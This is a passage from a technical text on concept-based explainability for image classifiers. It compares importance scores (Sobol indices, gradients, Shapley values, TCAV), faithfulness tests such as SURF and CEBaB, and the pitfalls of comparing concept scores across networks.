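*CRAFT* ranks its concepts with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It avoids TCAV's directional derivatives because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and more so the further the chosen layer is from the output. Instead, it multiplies the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1 and records how the output varies. As Fel and colleagues write it, the total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

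$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb E_{m_{\sim i}}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{m_i}\big(h((u\odot m)W)\,\big|\,m_{\sim i}\big)\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(h((u\odot m)W)\big)}.$$

The list $m$ holds the random numbers, $m_{\sim i}$ is all of them except the $i$-th, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The numerator is the average variance that remains when concept $i$ changes and every other concept stays fixed.

The simplest scheme for the police van is to switch each concept fully on or off with equal probability. The outputs 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.1025. Switching only the wheels gives a variance of 0.1225 without the logo and 0.0025 with it, which averages 0.0625. The wheels' index is therefore 0.0625/0.1025 = 0.61, and the logo's index is the same. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the variance due to the interaction between wheels and logo.

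A variance has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the class score can have as high an index as one that raises it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a second measure.

### Gradients

Gradient scores measure how the output responds to a small change in the amount of a concept. Three common ones are

$$\text{Gradient}_i=\frac{\partial h(uW)}{\partial u_i},\qquad \text{Gradient-times-input}_i=u_i\,\frac{\partial h(uW)}{\partial u_i},$$

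$$\text{Integrated gradients}_i=u_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial h(zW)}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z=\alpha u}d\alpha .$$

The first is TCAV's directional derivative along $W_i$, up to a factor of the vector's length. ACE's TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a path from no concepts to the concept amounts in the image.

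The four police-van scores don't determine a gradient, because a gradient depends on how the class score changes between "absent" and "present". Suppose the class score is $0.1+0.7a+0.7b-0.6ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how present each concept is, from 0 to 1. With both concepts fully present, the gradient for the wheels is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Along the straight path from both absent to both present, it falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.1, so integrated gradients gives the wheels 0.4. This matches the Shapley value because of the formula assumed here, and the two may differ in a real network.

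| Score for the wheels | Value | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Removal | 0.1 | The loss if the wheels go and the logo stays |
| Addition | 0.7 | The gain from the wheels alone |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | The average gain over both orders of adding the concepts |
| Total Sobol index | 0.61 | The share of the variation that involves the wheels, alone or with the logo |
| Gradient | 0.1 | The rate of change for slightly more or less of the wheels |
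| TCAV score | 1.0 | How often that rate is positive, if all the class's images are like this one |

ACE's definition of importance doesn't quite match its score. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if its presence is necessary for the correct prediction, which is closest to asking what happens when the concept is removed. But the TCAV score for the wheels is 1.0 even though the network performs almost as well without them.

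### When the scores agree

The disagreements largely disappear at the last layer of many CNNs, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. If $w$ holds the weights for one class and $\beta$ is a constant, replacing the activations with $uW$ gives

$$\text{logit}=\beta+\sum_i u_i\,(W_i\cdot w).$$

Each concept has its own term, which doesn't depend on the others. Removing concept $i$ therefore lowers the logit by $u_i(W_i\cdot w)$, and adding it alone raises the logit by the same amount. The Shapley value must be the same too, since every order of adding the concepts gives the same contribution. Fel and colleagues show that gradient-times-input and integrated gradients also reduce to this product. (Their appendix gives integrated gradients an extra factor of one half, apparently a slip, which would not affect the ranking.)

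Other scores still differ at this layer. The plain gradient is $W_i\cdot w$, which doesn't include the amount $u_i$, so it is the same for every image, including images that don't contain the concept. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under small random changes, is zero for every concept because the gradient is constant. The Sobol index becomes proportional to the square of $u_i(W_i\cdot w)$, which removes the sign.

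Fel and colleagues also prove that four methods get the best possible results on three tests at this layer. The methods are removal, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and RISE, which averages the output over random maskings that keep the concept. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance and track the output. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in output with the sum of their scores. The proof relies on each concept contributing a separate term to the output. The effect of removing a group is therefore the sum of its members' effects, so taking the largest first is the best strategy.

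The two rules also agree only if the analyst explains the logit rather than the probability. If a two-class network has a logit of −2.2 when neither concept is present, and each concept adds 3.6, the probabilities are about 0.1 with neither concept, 0.8 with one and 0.99 with both. Each concept contributes 3.6 to the logit under either rule, but adding it alone raises the probability by 0.7, while removing it from the pair lowers the probability by only 0.19. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different scores for the same concept in the same network.

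Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that addition, removal and gradient-times-input give the same scores whenever the output is a linear function of the concept amounts plus a constant. They checked this on a ResNet-50 with concepts from PCA, NMF, k-means and an SAE, and the contributions added up to the output except for rounding error. At earlier layers, the three rules may differ. Kůr and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting error, but in their test with a nonlinear decoder it was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, which makes it too loose to be much help in practice.

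### From single images to a class

Most of these scores apply to one image, and averaging them over a class can hide that the network recognises different images by different concepts. Fel and colleagues therefore report each concept's prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is based on how often the concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

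For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A "pile of round, yellow objects" was much less reliable, and accuracy was only 40% on the images where it dominated. The network also classified an orange as a lemon because of the texture of its peel, so a high importance score doesn't mean that a concept is a good reason for the prediction.

### Testing ACE's ranking

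Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's highest-ranked concepts mattered to Inception-V3. They divided 1,000 validation images from their 100 classes into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score. Adding the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

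These tests change several concepts at once, which helps when concepts can replace each other. Removing either the wheels or the logo from the police van lowers the network's output for that class by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. But the result supports the top five concepts as a group and gives little evidence about their order or the size of any single score. Removing segments also produces unusual images, which may themselves confuse the network.

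Pasting a class's top four concepts onto a blank image was a more demanding test, because it destroyed the object's structure. Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 such images per class, and in over half of the classes the network classified more than 40% of the images correctly. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper prints 0.001%).

Some concepts, including zebra skin and the patterns of lionfish and king snakes, seemed to be enough for the network to recognise the animal without its shape. This is good evidence that some of ACE's concepts are jointly sufficient, but it doesn't show that the network needs them. A network that recognises zebras by either their skin or their outline could pass this test and still recognise a zebra with its stripes painted over.

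### A network whose contributions add up

The methods so far score the concepts of a trained network, usually after replacing its activations with an approximation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the network so that it computes its predictions from the concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of their contributions.

FaCT starts from a B-cos network. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. A B-cos layer has no constants, and it scales each weighted sum according to how well the input's direction matches the weights:

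$$f(x)=\tilde W(x)\,x,\qquad \tilde W(x)=\hat W\odot\big|\cos(\hat W,x)\big|^{B-1}.$$

Each row of $\hat W$ has length 1, and $B$ controls how strongly a poor match reduces the output. For a given input, the layer multiplies that input by a weight matrix. A stack of such layers is also equivalent to a single matrix for that input, so the contributions still add up when the concepts come from an early layer.

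Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert an SAE between two layers and send only its reconstruction onwards. If $U_{i,j,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the logit of class $c$ is

$$L_c=\sum_k\text{Contribution}_k^c,\qquad \text{Contribution}_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^{c}(U)_{i,j,k}\,U_{i,j,k}.$$

In one image of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. Because classes share concepts, the concepts can also be used to investigate why the model confuses two classes. When FaCT misclassified a basketball scene as volleyball, concepts that appeared to show a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits.

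The SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in all the CNNs and vision transformers tested, compared with the same B-cos networks without it. The drop seems small, but it doesn't include any effect of switching to a B-cos network. Someone with an ordinary CNN would have to make that switch, and the explanation would then apply to the new network.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also removed concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than when they used plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. At one early layer, removing a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy because a small group contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did better when they protected that group from removal.

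### Are the scores causal effects?

Removal and addition scores are causal effects in a narrow sense, because they come from changing one internal variable and rerunning the rest of the network. Correlations between concepts in the images can't affect that result, although they may have affected which concept directions the discovery method found. A Shapley value for a single prediction averages these effects over different combinations of the other concepts. A Sobol index measures how much the output varies when the analyst changes the concepts at random, and a gradient gives the effect of a very small change.

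ConceptSHAP is different because completeness measures what someone could predict from the concepts, whether or not the network uses them. In the 100 invented street photographs, cars usually accompany bicycles but have no effect on the "bicycle" score. Suppose the classifier is always right and its activations also encode cars. The function $g$ can then map "car" to the activations of a typical bicycle photograph, which gives the right answer for 90 of the 100 photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so "car" alone has a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, while "bicycle" alone and the pair both have 1. Because of the same confounding that made ConExp misleading, ConceptSHAP gives cars (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, although removing them would not change the "bicycle" score.

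FaCT's contributions are not removal effects either, because the weights $\tilde W(U)$ depend on which concepts are present. For example, a B-cos unit with $B=2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and two concepts with an activation of 1 each has a weighted sum of 1.4 and a cosine of 0.99. Its output is 1.39, of which the second concept contributes 0.79. Without that concept, the weighted sum and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is 0.36. Removing the concept therefore lowers the output by 1.03. The contributions describe exactly how the unit computed this output, but not what it would compute if a concept were missing.

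Scores that start from rebuilt activations measure a concept's effect on the rebuilt version of the network. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, NMF left a relative error of 0.57 in the last-layer activations of a ResNet-50. This error may affect predictions less than its size suggests, since Kůr and colleagues found that most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. But even exact scores for the rebuilt network would not account for any remaining difference between its predictions and those of the original.

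None of these scores is a CaCE, because none measures what happens when someone adds wheels to a photograph. That change would probably alter several concept amounts at once, along with activations that the dictionary doesn't cover. Yeh and colleagues tested changes to the input of a CNN that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They appended short passages typical of each concept to the reviews and measured the average prediction. Blunt criticism lowered it from 0.516 to 0.103, while milder negative passages lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews, which the blunt concept doesn't explain well. If so, the milder concept contributes slightly more to accuracy over the whole collection, even though adding the blunt one to a review changes the prediction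 nearly three times as much.

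## Checking that a concept explanation reflects the network

Suppose an analyst finds that "striped" is the most important concept for a CNN's zebra predictions. The concepts and their scores may still not add up to the network's output. The score for "striped" may also mispredict what happens when someone edits the stripes out of an image, or the vector labeled "striped" may represent something else. An explanation can pass a check for one of these faults and fail the checks for the others.

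### Deletion tests

A common check is to delete concepts in order of importance and record how fast the accuracy or the class logit falls. A steeper fall counts as evidence for a better explanation. Tests differ in where and how they delete concepts. The ACE test covers image segments with grey, the MCD test fills them with plausible background, and the CRAFT test sets the amount of a concept to zero inside the network.

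Kumar and Ahuja object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that it is unclear how to delete a concept. The replacement has to remove the concept completely without changing any other concept, and neither grey pixels nor zeros guarantee this. For example, a grey patch over a zebra's flank hides the stripes, but it also hides the fur and adds a sharp-edged shape.

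They also object that the altered images or activations may be unrealistic. A network's output for such inputs may reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. More realistic deletions would help, but they require an accurate model of what real inputs look like.

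### A surrogate with nothing to learn

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which tests an explanation without deleting anything. It uses a simpler model, called a surrogate, to estimate the network's output from the explanation, then measures how far the estimate is from the actual output. They want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because readers of the explanation have to make the same calculation in their heads. The surrogate should use both the concepts and their importance scores, and the comparison should cover every class, not only the predicted one.

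SURF copies the form of a CNN's last layer, which multiplies the activations by a list of weights for each class. Such a list has a direction and a length, so it resembles a single concept with an importance score. SURF replaces it with the $K$ concepts that a discovery method found for class $i$:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,\mathcal P(h;V_i)_k .$$

Here $h$ is the image's activations, $V_i$ is the set of concept directions for the class, $\mathcal P(h;V_i)_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. If a photograph contains 2 units of "stripes" with an importance of 3 and 1 unit of "grass" with an importance of 0.5, the surrogate's "zebra" logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the network's logit is 7, the error is 0.5. (Both figures leave out the layer's constant.)

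SURF reports the average error over all logits and also compares the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SURF}_{\mathrm{EMD}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\big|p_i(x)-\hat p_i(x)\big| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images. With true probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and surrogate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.3. In other words, the surrogate has put 30% of the probability on the wrong classes. The measure runs from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to interpret than a logit error. But it gives little weight to unlikely classes, so Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting both.

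### Testing the tests with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes. In their perfect explanation, the direction of each weight vector in the last layer is a concept, and the vector's length is that concept's importance. A second explanation keeps these directions but has random importances, and a third has random directions and random importances.

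They then applied SURF and two older evaluations, one each from the ICE and ConceptSHAP papers. Each cell below gives the share of images for which the surrogate picked the network's top class, followed by the probability error.

| Evaluation | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
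| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The ICE evaluation runs the last layer on rebuilt activations and never uses the importances, so it can't detect random ones. It is a reasonable check on the concepts, but it doesn't test claims about their importance, such as "stripes matter more than grass".

The ConceptSHAP evaluation gave the perfect explanation a score of 9.0%, far below the fully random one. A simple weighted sum can reproduce the output from the perfect explanation, so the low score must reflect a failure of the small neural network that rebuilds the activations, which has about a million parameters to train. However, the random explanation scored higher only with the original training loss, not with an alternative one, and the average logit error rose from 1.97 to 168.2 as the explanation became random.

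SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. Its score in the first column is perfect by design, because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it explains. Agreement on the top class is a poor measure, because the surrogate with random importances still predicted the right class 97.5% of the time, even though its probabilities were almost as wrong as those from a fully random explanation.

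### Which discovery methods did well

Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven discovery methods with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds concepts with singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA, and scores them with gradients. The table gives the probability error for three CNNs, so lower is better. The ResNet-50 column comes from the main experiment, and the other two come from the appendix to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

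| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | – | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |

The SAE did best on all three networks, but even at its best it put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On ResNet-50, *CRAFT* and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the fully random explanation. The ranking also depends on the measure. On VGG11, the surrogate built from ICE's concepts picked the network's top class for 93.7% of images, compared with 62.4% for the SAE.

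MCD did best on MobileNetV2, a CNN that predicted facial attributes. Its surrogate got 96.6% of the attributes right, compared with 81.9% for the SAE, 19.6% for *CRAFT* and 50% for guessing. *CRAFT* may do so badly here because its concept amounts and Sobol indices can't be negative, so its sum can't represent evidence against an attribute. Only CDISCO and the SAE could handle a vision transformer that estimated people's ages. The SAE surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

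Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, for two main reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts only in images of that class, so those concepts work poorly when the surrogate computes the "zebra" logit for a photograph of a chair. Second, most don't require their concepts to account for the logits, and those that do can rely on a leftover part that nobody can interpret and that SURF excludes.

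These results are a reason for caution when adding up concept scores, but they don't show that the concepts are wrong, because SURF tests concepts and importances together. In its benchmark, ICE's importances came from TCAV and those of *CRAFT* were Sobol indices, neither of which measures a signed contribution to the logit. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja used the dot product of the class weights and the concept direction, which is what the last layer multiplies by the concept's amount. Part of MCD's lead may therefore come from its importance scores. SURF also tests whether an explanation reproduces every class's logit, while most of these methods are designed to explain one class at a time.

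### Faithfulness and the number of concepts

More concepts don't always make an explanation more faithful. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests a natural point to stop adding them. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other four methods barely improved or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

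The number of concepts people can use also limits an explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts appeared in photographs of scenes. With 8 concepts on the list, the workers found 71.7% of those present, and with 32 they found 56.8%. When they used the explanation to guess which of four classes the network had chosen, they were right about 64% of the time, hardly better than people who saw only example images, who were right 60% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, and only 6% of participants preferred 64. An SAE dictionary can contain thousands, so an analyst has to show a small selection and then check that it is faithful to the network.

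### Earlier layers

SURF works only at the last layer, because the relation between concepts and logits is nonlinear at earlier layers. Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work. Someone studying textures in the middle of a CNN can still compare the network's outputs with and without rebuilt activations, as the ICE evaluation does. SAE researchers often report the KL divergence between the two outputs. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, this divergence is useful for ranking SAEs, but a single value is hard to interpret. The comparison also ignores importance scores.

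Despite its faults, deletion is still one of the few options for importance scores at earlier layers, where SURF does not yet apply. Deletion inside the network is safest at the last layer, where SURF can replace it. Each concept there has its own term in the logit, so unusual activations do no harm. When pixels or earlier layers are edited, the network may behave unpredictably.

### Known effects in edited text

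A faithful surrogate reproduces the network's output on unmodified images, but its scores may not predict how that output changes when a concept changes. To check whether they do, an analyst needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is such a collection, but of text rather than images. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, for example from negative to positive. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

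For a review with the concept at value $c$ and its rewritten version with the value $c'$, the individual causal concept effect is the change in the network's output:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}\big(x^{c},x^{c'}\big)=f\big(x^{c'}\big)-f\big(x^{c}\big).$$

The output $f$ is a list of class scores, so the effect is a list too. Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "bad", "mixed" and "good", and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after someone edits the review to call the food excellent. The effect is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). An explanation that predicts (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has an error of 0.28, the straight-line distance between the two lists. Abraham and colleagues average this error over all pairs. They also report two other versions, one comparing only the directions of the effects and the other only their sizes.

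Averaging the individual effects gives a CaCE. In a classifier based on the language model BERT, changing a review's description of the service from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, while ratings by people rose by 0.98. For food, the increases were 1.90 for the classifier and 1.84 for people. An explanation of the network should be checked against the network's effects, even where they differ from people's.

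The experiment's baseline takes another original review whose predicted labels match those of the rewritten one, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts the output for the review that was rewritten. This requires no explanation method. Abraham and colleagues compared the baseline with ConExp, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and three other methods, and it was the best at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. Only INLP and S-Learner matched it on any measure. INLP removes the directions from which a linear classifier could read the concept, and S-Learner predicts the network's output from the concept labels.

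This is a poor result for TCAV and ConceptSHAP, but the comparison favored the baseline. Unlike them, the baseline was given the value the concept would change to and predicted labels for the other aspects, so it could compare reviews that matched on those aspects, much as backdoor adjustment does. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt TCAV to output its derivatives, which describe the effect of a very small change, not of a rewritten review. The experiments covered only text classifiers, so they are only a reason for caution about CNNs. Text does have the advantage that a person can rewrite a sentence without an image generator. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) later used 19,684 pairs from the same collection as training data.

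### Looking for an image counterpart

Ground truth is harder to get for photographs. Bjøru and colleagues generate altered faces, for instance with glasses or grey hair, to explain why a classifier considers someone young. These pictures come from a generative model and are used to produce the explanation, so they can't also serve as an independent check on it. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of medical images, the true causal effects are known for synthetic digits but not for the medical scans. When two of the study's methods changed lung size, they also wrongly added or removed pleural effusion in about 30% of cases. A benchmark made with such edits would include the effusion's effect in the measured effect of lung size.

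Synthetic images avoid this problem. In Nicolson and colleagues' Elements dataset, each image contains several objects with a chosen colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. Each class follows a rule, such as "contains a striped triangle". A network can't be accurate unless it uses both stripes and triangles and detects them in the same object. Drawing an image takes 0.004 seconds, so an experimenter can make many versions of the dataset with different correlations.

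Elements provides a known rule, whereas *CEBaB* provides a measured effect for each pair. An experimenter could also measure such effects with Elements by redrawing a picture with one property changed, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars. But a method that works on simple shapes may not work on photographs.

### The same concept at different layers

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, along with ImageNet, to find out when a concept vector misleads. They call the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from two layers consistent if adding either has the same result further on. With $f$ for the part of the network between the layers, this means

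$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

for the activations $a$ of every image. They prove that this can hold only if $f$ is a linear function plus a part that repeats with period $v_1$, which would be a strange coincidence in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even a "striped" vector optimised to satisfy the equation did not satisfy it exactly. Ordinary CAVs came closer than random vectors.

In practice, a concept's TCAV scores can contradict each other across layers. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards near the end of the network but not earlier, although every layer tested could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy.

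To measure how consistently layers agree, Nicolson and colleagues count the share $q$ of layers where the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors, and compute $|2(q-0.5)|$. This is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. If three of four layers are above the average, it is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)| = 0.5. The measure averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, so the layers usually agreed, but 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. An analyst who tests a single layer can't tell whether the layers disagree about the concept.

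### Entangled vectors and fixed positions

In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. TCAV then gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", where colour should have been irrelevant. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become more similar, so a test of one partly tested the other. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used colour, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. But a network that treated red as a small extra sign of a triangle could also have done so, and testing it on red striped squares would be more informative.

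One recommended check is to compute the cosine similarity between the concept activation vectors (CAVs), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If concepts that should be unrelated have similar vectors, their scores are hard to separate. Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often point in opposite directions, so a "red" vector can also represent "not blue" and "not green".

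A CAV can also depend on position. If the stripes in the probe images are always on the left, the CAV will represent stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by arranging the CAV's numbers in the layer's grid and measuring the length of the vector at each position, where large values on one side show the bias. They also use this dependence on position deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left got high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance.

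### A melanoma classifier with plausible scores

These checks matter most when an explanation looks convincing. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested concepts that dermatologists use. TCAV scores for irregular features were high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

The concept vectors behind these medical scores were poor. With random images as the negative set, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other, probably because both used the same negative images. Nicolson and colleagues therefore reject both sets of scores.

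Vectors for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the photograph, were 80–90% accurate. But the ruler had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. The accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than 1%, which gave no good reason to prefer either layer, so the study reached no conclusion about rulers. Randomly flipping the probe images improved the vectors for confounders, which suggests that some of the original sets showed the confounder more often on one side of the picture.

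### A different probe dataset

The choice of positive images can change an explanation just as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts that appear in both. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

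For comparison, two random directions in a space with 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Many different directions can separate the same two sets of images, so both "rock" vectors can detect rock well and still have a low similarity. High accuracy on held-out images from one collection doesn't rule this out.

The choice of collection also affected other methods. NetDissect names a channel after the concept that activates it most, and 60 of 123 channels got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A simple linear explanation of the class "hockey arena" relied on grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but on playthings and roads with Pascal. Concept frequency may be part of the reason, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

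Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They also advise against concepts that are harder to learn than the class they explain, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a screen door. The median concept in a standard collection had a learnability of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. This gap may be exaggerated, because the class figures came from a network trained to recognise those classes, whereas the concept figures came from a linear classifier on top of fixed activations.

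### Is the concept in the picture?

A simpler check is whether the concepts named in an explanation appear in the image at all. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a score. If $q_1,\dots,q_l$ are the $l$ most important concepts for an image and $\Lambda$ is the set of concepts that people marked as present, then

$$\rho_l=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf 1\big[q_j\in\Lambda\big].$$

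The score is 2/3 if two of the top three concepts are present in the image. Aysel and colleagues applied it to post-hoc concept bottleneck models on bird photographs. Such a model keeps most of a trained network, measures how well an image matches the CAV of each named concept, and predicts the class from these measurements with a new final layer. A concept's importance for an image is its match multiplied by its weight in that layer. Even the most important concepts were often missing from the image.

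For concepts that are present, a second metric checks whether the activations match the CAV most strongly near the part that the concept describes. It maps the match by multiplying each channel's activation map by the CAV's entry for that channel and averaging the results. Aysel and colleagues found that many of these maps covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part, which they attribute partly to concepts that naturally occur together. However, a position in a late layer only roughly indicates a location in the image, because each value there depends on a large area of the image.

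A low score on either metric is evidence against the concept's name, but the model may still rely heavily on the vector. In SURF's randomisation test, by contrast, the last layer's own weights count as a perfect explanation even if nobody can say what they represent.

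## Why concept scores from two networks cannot simply be compared

The two equally accurate CNNs in the earlier example had TCAV scores of 0.9 and 0.7 for "striped", but we cannot safely conclude that the first network relies more on stripes. This is true even if both scores passed every check, with accurate concept vectors, agreement between layers and a clear difference from random vectors. Those checks assess each score within its own network, so they do not test whether 0.9 means the same thing in both networks.

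Some of the obstacles are conventions, which two analysts could settle by agreeing on a unit or a set of images. Others would remain, because the two networks have different layers and different internal concepts.

### Scores on different scales

For four zebra photographs, the directional derivatives along a "striped" vector might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 in network A, and 5, 4, 6 and −3 in network B. Three of the four are positive in each network, so both get a TCAV score of 0.75, although the average derivative is 400 times as large in B (3) as in A (0.0075). Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a metric that accounts for the size of the derivatives.

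The raw size of the derivatives isn't comparable either, because two networks with identical outputs can have different derivatives. Suppose an engineer doubles every activation at one layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network's output stays the same for every image, but every derivative at that layer is halved, because a step of fixed length is now smaller relative to the activations. Counting only the signs of the derivatives avoids this problem but loses the size of the effect. A reasonable compromise is to measure the step in standard deviations of the layer's activations along the concept's direction. The doubled layer then gets a step twice as long, and the two results agree.

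A TCAV score, because it counts signs, also can't rise much once it is near its maximum. In the experiments with objects pasted into bathrooms and showers, Goyal and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each mixture of images. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.694 and the TCAV score was 1.000. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 50% of showers, the true effect was 0.328 and the score was 0.944. The first network depended on the object more than twice as much as the second, but someone who saw only the TCAV scores would probably call them about equal.

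Scores that measure a change in the output have a different problem, which is that there is more than one sensible unit. Suppose that adding a concept raises the probability of the right class from 0.50 to 0.62 in network A and from 0.97 to 0.99 in network B. In probability, the concept matters more to A (0.12 against 0.02). In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, it matters more to B:

$$\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38}-\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50}=0.49,\qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}-\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03}=1.12 .$$

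Both calculations are correct. The concept removes about a quarter of the remaining doubt in A's prediction and two thirds of that in B's. Probability is the better unit for measuring how often the concept could change a decision, and log-odds for measuring how much evidence the network takes from it. Both are easy to report. If the two units rank the networks differently, which network relies more on the concept depends on which of these quantities the reader wants to know.

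The highest possible score can differ too. CaCE can reach 1 for a two-class network, but the ten-class average that Goyal and colleagues use for the coloured digits can't exceed 0.2. Their largest true effects, 0.694 for the pasted objects and 0.094 for the digits, differ by a factor of seven, but as shares of the maximum they are 69% and 47%. With $K$ classes the maximum is $2/K$, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes can't score above 0.002.

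(Their formula for a concept with $N$ possible values adds a further trap. Read literally, it sums over the $N-1$ other values but divides by $N$, so a two-valued concept would get half of its ordinary CaCE.)

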